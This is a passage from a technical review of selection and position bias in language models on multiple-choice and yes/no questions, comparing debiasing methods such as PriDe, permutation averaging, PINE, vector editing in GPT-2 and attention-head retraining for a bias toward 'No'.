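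PriDe is therefore an offset on the logits of the option letters. It needs no labeled answers, and it doesn't assume that the right answers are evenly spread over the letters, because the evidence cancels within each question.

In the made-up example below, the question is which planet is the largest. The content terms for Mars, Venus, Saturn and Jupiter are in the ratio 1:1:2:4, so they favor the right answer, Jupiter. The model's letter preferences for A to D are in the ratio 6:2:1:1.

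| Options at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, Venus, Saturn, Jupiter | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 | Mars |
| Jupiter, Mars, Venus, Saturn | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 | Jupiter |
| Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Saturn |
| Venus, Saturn, Jupiter, Mars | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 | Venus |
| Estimated letter prior | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

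The model answers A every time, even though A is a different planet each time. The last row recovers the ratio 6:2:1:1 exactly. Suppose the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.35, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.12 on a new question. Dividing by the prior gives 0.6, 1.2, 2.9 and 1.2, so the answer changes from A to C.

The factorisation can fail in two ways. First, the letter prior may differ between questions, so that the average prior is wrong for many of them. Suppose the model has no letter preference on one question and gives 0.50 to A, the right answer, and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 to B, C and D. Dividing by the same prior gives 0.8, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0, which changes the answer to B. Second, the content term may depend on the order of the options. An option such as "both of the above" changes its meaning when it moves, and even an ordinary option may seem better or worse after a strong competitor.

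### PriDe against averaging over orders

Permutation debiasing can also average the bias out of each question separately, by returning the option text with the highest average probability over several orders. In the planet example, Jupiter averages 0.44 over the four rotations and Saturn comes second with 0.26. Averaging over all orders takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five, so Zheng and colleagues mostly used the rotations, which take four or five. These are the average changes for their 20 models without solved examples:

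| Treatment | ARC: runs per question | ARC: spread | ARC: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: runs per question | CommonsenseQA: spread | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, prior from 5% of questions | 1.15 | -5.6 | +1.3 | 1.2 | -6.9 | +1.7 |
| PriDe, prior from 40% of questions | 2.2 | -7.3 | +2.9 | 2.6 | -8.9 | +4.0 |
| Averaging over rotations | 4 | -8.6 | +5.7 | 5 | -11.2 | +7.9 |

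PriDe removes most of the spread with little extra computation, but it raises accuracy much less than averaging does. Estimating the prior from a larger sample doesn't seem to improve it. PriDe answers the questions in the estimation sample by averaging, and excluding their share of the gain, dividing by the prior raises ARC accuracy on the remaining questions by about 1.1 points. The same figure accounts for the gain when 40% of the questions are used for estimation. Averaging gains 5.7 points, and 0.4 × 5.7 + 0.6 × 1.1 is 2.9.

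With the same small amount of compute, though, PriDe is the better choice. A limit of 1.15 runs per question allows averaging on only one ARC question in 20, which would raise overall accuracy by about 0.3 points.

Averaging improves accuracy more than PriDe does because it combines several imperfect predictions for the same question as well as removing a letter preference. On MMLU, averaging changed 50.6% of LLaMA-7B's answers. Of those changes, 40.7% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 21.3% did the reverse. PriDe changed 27.2% of the answers, mostly low-confidence ones, and its corrections only slightly outnumbered its new errors (30.7% of the changes against 25.6%).

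PriDe can also add bias where there was little. Llama-2 70B's spread rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge. The estimated prior carried over reasonably well to other subject areas, although accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different.

### Answers that still change with the order

If the letter prior were the same for every question and the content term never depended on order, PriDe would make a model give the same answer in every order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows that PriDe falls far short of this. Park and Lee tested 41 open models from seven families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, on 12 benchmarks, and asked every question with its options in every rotation.

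They call a question flipping if the chosen option text changes between rotations. A question that doesn't flip contributes one answer to each letter, because its chosen text visits every letter once. Only flipping questions can make the letter counts uneven. If $F$ is the share of questions that flip, $f$ the distribution of all answers over the letters and $g$ the distribution for flipping questions alone, then

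$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

A bias score based on letter counts depends on both how often answers change and how strongly the changing answers favour certain letters. PriDe reduces the second by about a third but barely changes the first.

For comparison, Ok and colleagues tested a form of averaging that takes little compute. They asked each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplied the two probabilities of each option text. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. Placement range is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy when all the right answers are put at the same letter.

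| Correction | Placement range | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 points | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 points |

PriDe and reversal perform almost equally well on placement range, but reversal resolves far more of the flips. The two methods work well together because they miss different things. Reversing four options pairs A with D and B with C, so each option receives the average preference for its two letters. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out completely. A preference for A alone, written as (3, -1, -1, -1), becomes (1, -1, -1, 1), so the product still favours the outer letters. PriDe removes both kinds of preference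 if they are the same for every question.

A model can flip less often because it settles on a wrong answer. Under reversal, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In about nine of ten of these new cases, the model had already been choosing that wrong option most often.

The flips that remain after PriDe show where an offset stops working, which is mostly on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities. Ok and colleagues don't determine whether these flips come from letter preferences specific to each question, errors in the estimated prior or content terms that depend on the order, but an internal explanation could.

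### Why a transformer treats reordered options differently

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces order effects to the transformer architecture. Only two operations in a transformer depend on token order. Most operations, including the feed-forward layers, the normalisation and the projections that prepare the attention inputs, act on each token separately and would give it the same result anywhere in the prompt.

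With causal attention, a token's internal vectors depend only on that token and the tokens before it. The model therefore processes option A without any information from the other options, but if that option is swapped with option D, its vectors also depend on the three options before it. The swap changes the vectors for both options, even though their texts stay the same.

Position encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. In the common rotary form, the model rotates each vector it compares by an angle that depends on its token's position, and attention tends to weaken with distance.

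To separate the effects of causal attention and rotary position encoding, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. They compared normal runs with runs in which they blocked attention between documents but kept the position encodings. The results suggest that causal attention generally biases the model toward distant content and rotary encoding biases it toward nearby content. If so, a model's position preference depends on the balance between these effects, which may be why it varies so much between models and tasks.

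The derivation is sound, but it explains only where information about order enters the network. It does not predict which position a given model will favour or explain a preference for the letter A itself, which could exist in a network with no order effects.

### Making the answer independent of order

Wang and colleagues base their method, PINE, on this account. It changes the attention computation so that the order of chosen prompt segments, such as documents or candidate answers, cannot affect the output. It requires no retraining.

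1. Let the tokens of each segment attend to all the other segments, including later ones. Within a segment, keep the usual causal order, since a sentence would lose its meaning without it.
2. For each segment, calculate how much attention it gives to every other segment before any position encoding. Divide by the length of the segment it attends to, so that long segments gain no advantage.
3. Assign new positions from these scores. The segment that is doing the reading counts as last, and the segments it attends to most come nearest to it. Tokens after the segments, including the answer, get their own ordering in the same way.
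4. Do this in every layer and every attention head.

The proof is by induction on the layers. The initial token vectors don't depend on the order of the segments. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on that order, neither do the attention scores, the new positions or the layer's output. The final answer therefore doesn't depend on the order either.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE mainly on judges that pick the better of two responses. The results below are for the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons. The column of means is calculated from the two columns before it.

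| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Mean of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The paper compares PINE with random ordering and reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But four of these five judges score lower in random order than when the better response is always first or always second. That is strange, because a random order only mixes the two placements, so its accuracy should be near their mean. Compared with that mean, PINE gains 0.2 points on Llama-3 8B and 3.5 on Llama-3 70B, and loses almost 7 on Qwen1.5 72B. On the whole of RewardBench, its advantage over the mean is below 2 points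 for most of the models.

On questions with 10 retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above the normal model's average over document positions, but with 20 documents it scored 2.0 points below that average. It avoided the normal model's losses when the relevant document was in a bad position. PINE also raised accuracy on math word problems, where the segments are the problem's conditions, by 12.6 points in a 7B model and 5.3 points in a 110B model.

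### What PINE gains over averaging

Averaging over all orders gives the same invariance without access to the weights. Whichever order the user starts with, the set of orders is the same, so the average is too. Averaging over rotations alone gives a weaker guarantee, because swapping two options produces a different set of rotations. Among the models that Ok and colleagues ran on all 24 orders of four options, the answer changed under another balanced set of four orders for about one in ten questions that had a stable answer under the rotations.

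With two responses, PINE is no faster than asking in both orders, since both take about twice as long as a normal run. With 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as a normal run, while trying 20 rotations takes 20 runs. There are far too many possible orders to try them all. PINE also works for open-ended text, where there are no label probabilities to average.

PINE was more accurate than permutation in the direct comparison. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, Llama-3 8B scored 73.4% with PINE and 69.0% with permutation, and Qwen1.5 7B scored 63.0% and 58.2%. On the whole benchmark, the differences were only 0.8 and 0.2 points. Both are small models from 2024. The permutation score for Llama-3 8B is also below the mean of the two fixed placements, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed.

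For lettered options, PINE also doesn't remove the preference for particular letters, which Zheng and colleagues found to be the largest part of the bias. If the segment is "A. Mars", moving it down the list has no effect on the answer. But relabelling it "B. Mars" changes the segment's text, so a preference for the letter A can still decide the answer. Averaging over orders of the answers while keeping the letters in place deals with both the letter and position preferences.

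In PINE, knowing the mechanism led to a correction that no offset could reproduce, with a proof that it works as claimed. PINE is most useful when there are many segments or the answers are free text. For an ordinary question with four lettered options, a user who can run the model four times has less reason to use it.

### Pruning, voting and retraining

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, looked for the bias near the end of the network. They asked the same question in different orders and subtracted the average internal state behind the right answers from the average behind the wrong ones. Averaging over 32 questions gave a bias vector $b$, which was largest in the final layers. Their model of a biased network is

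$$\text{logits}(x) \approx \big(h(x) + b\big)\,W$$

where $h(x)$ is the unbiased state and $W$ the output matrix. They then set to zero the 32 rows of $W$ that interact most strongly with $b$, or 128 rows in the model Bloomz.

Taken literally, this equation supports output recalibration, because the term $bW$ is the same for every input and an offset would remove it exactly. Deleting rows, like the deletions in UniBias, can also remove useful evidence. The rule for choosing rows is questionable because it sums each row's effect over the whole vocabulary, whereas a preference for A over B depends on the difference between two entries of the row. A row that raised every token equally could rank high without changing any answer.

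Choi and colleagues combined pruning with a change to the prompt. They added an "I don't know" option and then ignored its probability when choosing the answer. The accuracies on ARC-Challenge were:

| Model | Uncorrected | Pruning | Extra option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 52.3 | 56.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 69.5 |

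Adding the extra option alone beat pruning alone in eight of the nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks, and it doesn't require access to the weights. The two fixes seem to complement each other for Llama-3 8B, but the uncorrected model scored 66.2% when asked to reason step by step, slightly more than with both fixes together.

*TINY* (Guda et al., 2025) proposes a faster form of majority voting, in which the model answers with the options in every order and the most frequent option text wins. Under causal attention, a token's internal vectors depend only on that token and those before it. Later options therefore depend on earlier ones, but a question that precedes its options has the same vectors in every order, so the model can compute them once and reuse them. The number of orders still grows factorially with the number of options.

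The group's longer paper of November 2025 adds LoRA-1, which trains a small update to the weights so that the model gives the same answer whatever the order of the options. This replaces the repeated runs with one round of training and doesn't need labelled answers. According to Ok and colleagues, the paper found that PriDe lowered the spread of recalls on average but raised other measures of bias, which fits their own finding that PriDe hardly reduces flips.

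Permutation-aware GRPO, the 2026 method that Zheng and colleagues compared with UniBias, uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Ordinary GRPO scores each of a model's answers against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The permutation-aware version forms the group from different orders of the same options and also rewards agreement across those orders. Unlike PINE, this training doesn't guarantee invariance on new questions. The reward also has to include accuracy, because a model can reach agreement by choosing the same wrong option in every order.

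None of these retraining methods requires knowing which components bias the model toward A. Researchers have traced such a bias to particular components in GPT-2, a much older model.

### Option bias in newer models

Open models still show the bias. Ok and colleagues tested models including Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and, using a conservative statistical test, found uneven letter choices in nearly two fifths of the model-benchmark combinations. Position preferences also appear when models write questions instead of answering them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions? (2026)* reports that Llama models often put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Without letters, the right answers moved toward the first position, so the letters seem to reduce a position preference in this task.

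The evidence is weaker for the strongest commercial models. Ok and colleagues gave MMLU questions to three OpenAI models from 2026 and asked for a one-letter reply. They also repeated one of the option orders, because these models can give different answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Answers that differ, same order repeated | Answers that differ, new order |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
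| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Of the three models, only gpt-6-luna changed its answers significantly more often when the option order changed. The test for uneven letter choices detected no unevenness in any of them.

High accuracy may hide a remaining letter preference. If a model's answer to a question flips when the options are rotated, at least one of the $K$ rotations gets a wrong answer, so at accuracy $A$ the share of questions that flip is at most $K(1-A)$. At 95% accuracy on four-option questions, at most 20% can flip, and a letter preference is visible only on those. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tamba, who tried every option order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that looks unbiased on MMLU may therefore still favour a letter on harder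 questions.

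## GPT-2's preference for option A

Li and Gao (2025), in *Anchored Answers*, traced GPT-2's preference for option A to individual feed-forward vectors. They call corrections such as PriDe superficial because these leave the cause of the bias unexplained, and they report that editing one vector can bring accuracy to 100%. That would be a better fix than any offset in the previous sections, but the figure depends heavily on which questions they tested and on what the edit added to the network.

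### How often GPT-2 answered A

The study uses five sets of questions. In the first, the model must say which of two people received something. In the second, it must give the order of three objects on a shelf, and in the third, a year later than a given one. The other two sets are ARC-Challenge, on science, and CommonsenseQA, on everyday knowledge. Li and Gao kept only questions whose right answer was not A, so every "A" was an error. The table shows the share of questions each model answered with A.

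| Questions (number of options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (2) | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Shelf order (3) | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Years (4) | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

When random words replaced the question and its options, GPT-2 Large still answered A 95% of the time, and GPT-2 XL always did. In one question about a shelf, reordering the options changed GPT-2 Small's logit for A only from 16.28 to 16.27. Both results suggest a nearly constant bias toward A, which is the kind an offset corrects.

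### Tracing the preference to single vectors

Li and Gao searched for the source in three steps.

1. Project the output of each feed-forward layer at the prompt's last token onto the vocabulary with the logit lens. Subtract the logit of the right letter from that of A, and average over the questions. The difference peaked near the end of the network, for example at layer 34 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers numbered from 0.
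2. Within the layers that favour A most, multiply the length of each vector by the absolute value of its weight, and take the ten vectors with the largest products.
3. Keep the vectors that raise A's logit by at least 4 more than the right letter's.

In GPT-2 Large, vector 1541 of layer 34 met these conditions every time on all five datasets. The tokens it promotes most are forms of "A", followed by words such as "An" and "Aires". In GPT-2 Small, vector 1853 of layer 9 also met them every time. Its top tokens are "The", "This", "A" and "There". These are common ways to begin a sentence, so GPT-2 Small may favour the letter A partly because "A" is also a word.

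Other vectors are harder to interpret. The search flagged vector 2103 in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large 70% of the time, although its top tokens include "romeda" and "maxwell".

A similar search over attention heads found several that favour A, including head 12 in layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, two such heads attended more to the letter A than to the correct letter in the example Li and Gao plotted.

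### Editing the vector and swapping the attention

For the first intervention, Li and Gao changed a flagged vector $v$ to

$$v' = v - u_A + \lambda\, u_c$$

where $u_A$ is the output vector for the letter A, $u_c$ is the output vector for another letter, and $\lambda$ is 8. They tested the edit only on questions that the original model had answered with A, so accuracy started at 0%. Editing vector 1541 in GPT-2 Large raised it to 96.7% on ARC-Challenge, 99.7% on CommonsenseQA and 100% on the other three datasets. Editing vector 1853 in GPT-2 Small gave 100% on all five. The main vector in GPT-2 Medium worked less well, with 99.4% on the names but 26.9% on CommonsenseQA.

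The second intervention swaps a head's attention to the letter A with its attention to the right letter. In layer 18, head 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the swap corrected 92% of the errors on names, 24% on ARC-Challenge and 2% on CommonsenseQA. In the other heads it corrected few errors or none. The result on names is good causal evidence that this head matters there, but the swap is circular as a general fix because it requires knowing the right answer.

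Editing the vectors also made the models slightly worse at other tasks. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 5% to 9%. Their scores for summarising news articles, which were between 16.8 and 21.7 before the edit, fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points. An offset applied only to multiple-choice answers doesn't affect these other tasks.

### Why the test favours any fix that lowers A

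Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives A, B, C and D the logits 5, 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting 2 from A's logit gives B the highest logit on every question.

| Right answer | Original answer | Answer after subtracting 2 from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A (right) | B (wrong) |
| B | A (wrong) | B (right) |
| C | A (wrong) | B (wrong) |
| D | A (wrong) | B (wrong) |
| Accuracy without the first question | 0% | 33% |
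| Accuracy on all four | 25% | 25% |

On the questions where A is never right, accuracy rises from 0% to 33%, even though the model has gained no information about the answers. Accuracy on the full set does not improve.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for GPT-2. A classifier that never answered A and guessed evenly among the other options would average 48% over the five datasets. It would score 100% on the names, where B is always right, 50% on the shelf questions, 33% on the years and ARC-Challenge, and 25% on CommonsenseQA. Li and Gao also tried putting one solved example in the prompt instead of editing the network. The four models, from smallest to largest, then averaged 47%, 44%, 38% and 23%, which is no better than this baseline.

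Li and Gao have the edited model predict the next token, so ordinary words compete with the answer letters. In their shelf example, GPT-2 Small gave "A" a logit of 16.28, "The" 15.61 and the correct answer, "B", 13.34. Lowering only the logit for "A" enough to change the answer would have made the model reply "The", so an output correction would have to compare only the logits of the answer letters.

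### Where the 100% comes from

Avoiding A cannot explain accuracies near 100% on CommonsenseQA, where the right answers are spread over four other letters. The edit formula gives the added letter only as "B/C/D/E", but the same notation is used elsewhere in the study for the right answer. If the edit were the same for every question, GPT-2 Small must already have ranked the right letter above the other three on nearly every question, which is hard to believe of so small a model. More likely, the edit added the right letter for each question and so supplied the answer. According to the published version, the gains carry over to a held-out tenth of the questions without access to the right answers, but GPT-2 Small scored 100% there too.

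The formula also shows how little of the effect comes from removing A. Let $m$ be the vector's weight on a given input. Suppose the two output vectors have the same squared length $L$, and ignore later layers and the final rescaling. The edit then changes the right letter's lead over A by

$$m\,(u_c - u_A)\cdot(\lambda u_c - u_A) = m\,(\lambda + 1)\,(L - u_A \cdot u_c)$$

At $\lambda = 8$, adding the other letter accounts for eight ninths of the change. Subtracting A alone would give the remaining ninth.

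Li and Gao reduced $\lambda$ step by step in their appendix. These are some of the accuracies on CommonsenseQA:

| Model and vector | How often flagged | $\lambda = 8$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, layer 9, vector 1853 | 100% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 1.0% |
| Small, layer 9, vector 788 | 50% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 26.9% |
| Large, layer 34, vector 1541 | 100% | 99.7% | 86.8% | 39.5% |
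| XL, layer 44, vector 4967 | 98% | 94.8% | 57.4% | 13.8% |

Accuracy fell sharply as $\lambda$ was reduced, although the amount of A subtracted stayed the same. In GPT-2 Small, it fell much less when vector 788 was edited than when vector 1853 was, even though the search had flagged vector 1853 twice as often. The top tokens of vector 788 are ordinary words such as "and", "in" and "to". Editing a vector may therefore work well because the vector has a large weight, whether or not it causes much of the bias. Editing equally active vectors that do not favour A would have tested this.

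The appendices don't include such a control. They also don't include an edit that only subtracts A, a test that subtracts a constant from A's output logit, or results for questions where A is right. Without results for those questions, we can't tell whether the edited models are less biased or have become biased against A.

### What the localisation adds to an offset

An offset measures only the total preference for A, while the vectors found by the search connect part of it to the token "A" and its use as an ordinary word. This suggests that the bias should weaken when the options have other labels, such as 1 to 4, but Li and Gao did not test that. Position may also contribute, since A always came first in their lists. One vector in GPT-2 Medium, which the search flagged 38% of the time, has "first" and "1" among its top tokens.

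The vectors are also part of the model's weights, so the tendency to promote "A" exists before the model reads any prompt. This fits the high rate of "A" answers to prompts of random words, and it suggests that an offset estimated from those prompts would work on real questions, at least for the two largest models.

The third finding is that the last one or two feed-forward layers counteract the bias by giving the right letter a higher logit than A. An offset can't reveal this, because it is calculated from the sum of all the layers. But since A was never right, a layer that lowered A on every question would look the same as one that raised whichever letter was right. Strengthening the layer would help more than an offset only in the second case.

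### How larger models choose a letter

Li and Gao left open whether their account holds for larger models. Later work has mostly studied how such models get multiple-choice questions right. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They ran each model on the same question with the right answer at A and then at B, and patched the last token's state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo, the state at layer 24 of 32 was the first to switch the answer from A to B on a simple colour task. In all three models, attention in a few middle layers selected the letter, and a small number of heads in later layers raised its logit.

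This does not rule out vectors like those in GPT-2, because patching can't reveal a bias that both runs share. Wiegreffe and colleagues did find a related preference when they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and Qwen at first gave high logits to A, B, C and D, which were not among the labels, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. Late layers in GPT-2 also worked against a preference for familiar labels, but they did not overcome it.

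In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) divide the process of answering a multiple-choice question into two stages. They trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Just after the last option, the middle layers contained the winning option's place in the list. The letter became readable only near the point where the model answers. When the letters were in a random order, the classifiers could still read the right place from the early states, but no longer the right letter.

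They also intervened on a single direction that marks an option as correct. Moving this mark from the right option to a wrong one closed 87% of the gap in the wrong letter's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen, so the mark affects the answer. It can't be the whole mechanism, though, because a model can't judge an option as it reads it if the question comes afterwards, as *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still scored 91.8% on easy science questions with the question last, compared with 98.6% with the question first. In three Llama models, nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the answer in both formats.

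A fixed preference for the token "A" also poorly explains the errors of newer models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D instead of favouring A. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared lists labelled A to D with lists labelled D to A. On hard questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A almost three times as often as expected. Qwen2.5-VL-3B leaned slightly toward A on easier questions, even when A came last. On hard questions, it favoured C in the usual order and D when D came first. A vector that always promotes "A" could not by itself produce Qwen's pattern.

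The two-stage account suggests where to look for these biases, although Wong and colleagues did not test for them. A bias that enters while the model picks an option would follow the option's place in the list, while one that enters as the model converts that place into a letter would follow the letter. One offset can correct both as long as A comes first. If the letters are shuffled, that offset will still correct the letter bias but will apply the position correction to the wrong options. A user can also find out whether a bias follows position or letter without examining the network's internals, by shuffling the letters as Zheng and colleagues did.

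## The bias toward answering No

Unlike the letters A to D, "No" has a meaning of its own. A model that answers "No" too often may prefer the word, reject claims too readily, or not know the answer. In 2024, Yu and colleagues called this excess negative bias, traced it to attention heads that attend to the word "No" in the prompt, and retrained those heads.

### Wrong refusals on reasoning questions

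Yu and colleagues used five datasets of questions that take several steps to answer. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions, MuSiQue of short-answer questions that require combining facts, GSM8K and MATH of mathematical problems, and AR-LSAT of logic puzzles. They turned short-answer questions into yes/no questions by adding a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" They used GPT-4 to generate wrong answers for the questions where "No" should be correct. In each dataset, "Yes" was the right answer to about half the questions.

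The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Qwen2 7B, all from 2024. When Llama answered "Yes" on MuSiQue, it was right 86% of the time (its precision), but it answered "Yes" to only 56% of the questions where that was correct (its recall). Qwen had a precision of 88% and a recall of 48%. Mistral's few "Yes" answers to the mathematical questions in GSM8K were unreliable. Its recall was 16%, and its precision was 52%, about what guessing would give.

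Gemma was an exception. Its recall was 84% on GSM8K and 81% on MATH, with a precision of about 55% on both, so on these questions it leaned toward "Yes".

### The negative attention score

The prompt instructed the models to answer Yes or No, so both words were there for attention heads to read. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a model tends to give the answer word it attends to more. For one head and one question, they defined the negative attention score as

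$$\text{NAS} = \sum_i \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the tokens after the instruction, and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to the word "No" in the instruction. The sum in brackets is large if the head attends to the answer words at all, and the logarithm is positive if the head attends more to "No". The following weights are invented.

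| Token | Attention to "Yes" | Attention to "No" | Sum | Log of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| "answer" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| "2" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Score of the head | | | | | 1.48 |

A head that gave "Yes" 0.001 and "No" 0.004 at every token would also attend four times as much to "No" as to "Yes" at the last two tokens, but its score would be only 0.02. A head that attended equally to both words would score zero. Adding the scores of all heads gives a score for the whole model. Longer questions tend to have scores further from zero because the sum includes more tokens.

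On 1,500 questions from three of the datasets, each model's score correlated with its confidence in "No", with Pearson correlations of 0.36 for Mistral, 0.48 for Qwen, 0.53 for Llama and 0.63 for Gemma. The score therefore accounts for 13% to 40% of the variation in confidence. In a regression that also included confidence in "Yes", the relationship was no longer significant for Llama.

A correlation of this kind could come from bias or from evidence that the answer is "No". If "No" is the right answer, a good model should be confident in it, and its heads may attend to that word because the model has computed the answer. The correlation also doesn't show whether the attention causes the answer or follows from an earlier decision.

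The score also doesn't reliably show which way a model leans. Gemma's score was 108 on StrategyQA, where its recall was only 68%, and 160 on GSM8K, where it leaned toward "Yes".

### Retraining the heads one at a time

The repair, negative attention score alignment (NASA), fine-tunes only selected attention heads. Because the highest-scoring heads were largely the same across subject areas, Yu and colleagues searched for them on a single separate dataset, HotpotQA.

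1. Ask the model the HotpotQA questions without supporting text, and keep those it answers correctly. Turn each into a yes/no question whose right answer is "Yes". If the model now answers "No", it is rejecting an answer that it gave itself a moment ago.
2. For each question, list the 100 heads with the highest scores. Keep the heads that appear in at least 90% of the lists, and of these take the 30 with the highest average score.
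3. Train the heads on the wrongly refused questions, with "Yes" as the target. Start with the highest-scoring head and change only its query and key weights, which determine where it attends.
4. Stop training a head when its score rises or falls below 0.5, or when the whole model's score rises. Undo the change if either score ends up higher than it was before.
5. End the procedure once the model's score on held-out refused questions falls below the lowest score it had on any question it correctly accepted.

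The last step guards against replacing the bias toward "No" with a bias toward "Yes". Every training example has the answer "Yes", so training on the examples alone would reward a model for always answering "Yes".

### What the retraining changed

Recall rose in all 20 model-dataset pairings, by an average of 18 points. Precision fell in 19 of them, and the average change was a loss of 2.5 points. Accuracy rose in 14 pairings and fell in six, for an average gain of 1.0 point. Without the yes/no conversion, accuracy on three of the datasets changed by less than one point.

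The table shows some results before and after retraining. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | "Yes" when "No" is right | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, StrategyQA | 87.1 → 87.7 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 79.5 → 87.5 | 6 → 12 | 2.37 → 2.32 |
| Llama, MuSiQue | 72.0 → 75.7 | 85.9 → 81.5 | 55.5 → 68.3 | 9 → 16 | 1.47 → 1.49 |
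| Llama, GSM8K | 53.7 → 54.5 | 58.7 → 53.1 | 33.6 → 83.8 | 24 → 74 | 0.29 → 0.34 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 50.1 → 51.2 | 51.8 → 50.9 | 16.3 → 78.2 | 15 → 76 | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 53.8 → 57.6 | 64.0 → 61.4 | 53.4 → 73.8 | 30 → 46 | 0.61 → 0.73 |

On GSM8K, retraining took Llama and Mistral from refusing most proposed answers to accepting most of them, right or wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that the method does not add an indiscriminate bias toward "Yes", because wrong refusals generally changed most often on questions the model could answer. That holds for Llama on MuSiQue. But on GSM8K, retraining also turned about 60% of Llama's correct refusals into wrong acceptances, even on problems it had solved when asked for the answer directly.

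They also point to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which rose in all 20 pairings. But on a balanced dataset, a classifier that always answers "Yes" has an F1 of 0.667. After retraining, Llama's F1 on GSM8K was 0.650 and Mistral's was 0.617, both lower. Without retraining, putting four solved examples in the prompt raised Mistral's F1 from 0.247 to 0.638.

Retraining also reduced Mistral's calibration error, but if a model is often confident and often wrong, anything that lowers its confidence will help. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the retraining with temperature scaling, which can lower confidence using the outputs alone.

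Randomly selected heads served as a control. The heads chosen by score gave a higher F1 in 19 of 20 pairings, so the selection clearly matters for moving answers toward "Yes". It matters much less for accuracy, which was higher with the chosen heads in nine pairings, higher with the random heads in ten and equal in one.

Retraining random heads also gave evidence that the score does not measure bias. It lowered Llama's score on MuSiQue from 200 to -957, which would mean a strong preference for "Yes" if the score measured bias, but recall only fell from 55.5% to 54.7%. In Mistral, it raised the score from 131 to 1,405, yet recall rose from 41.6% to 48.3%.

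### The threshold nobody moved

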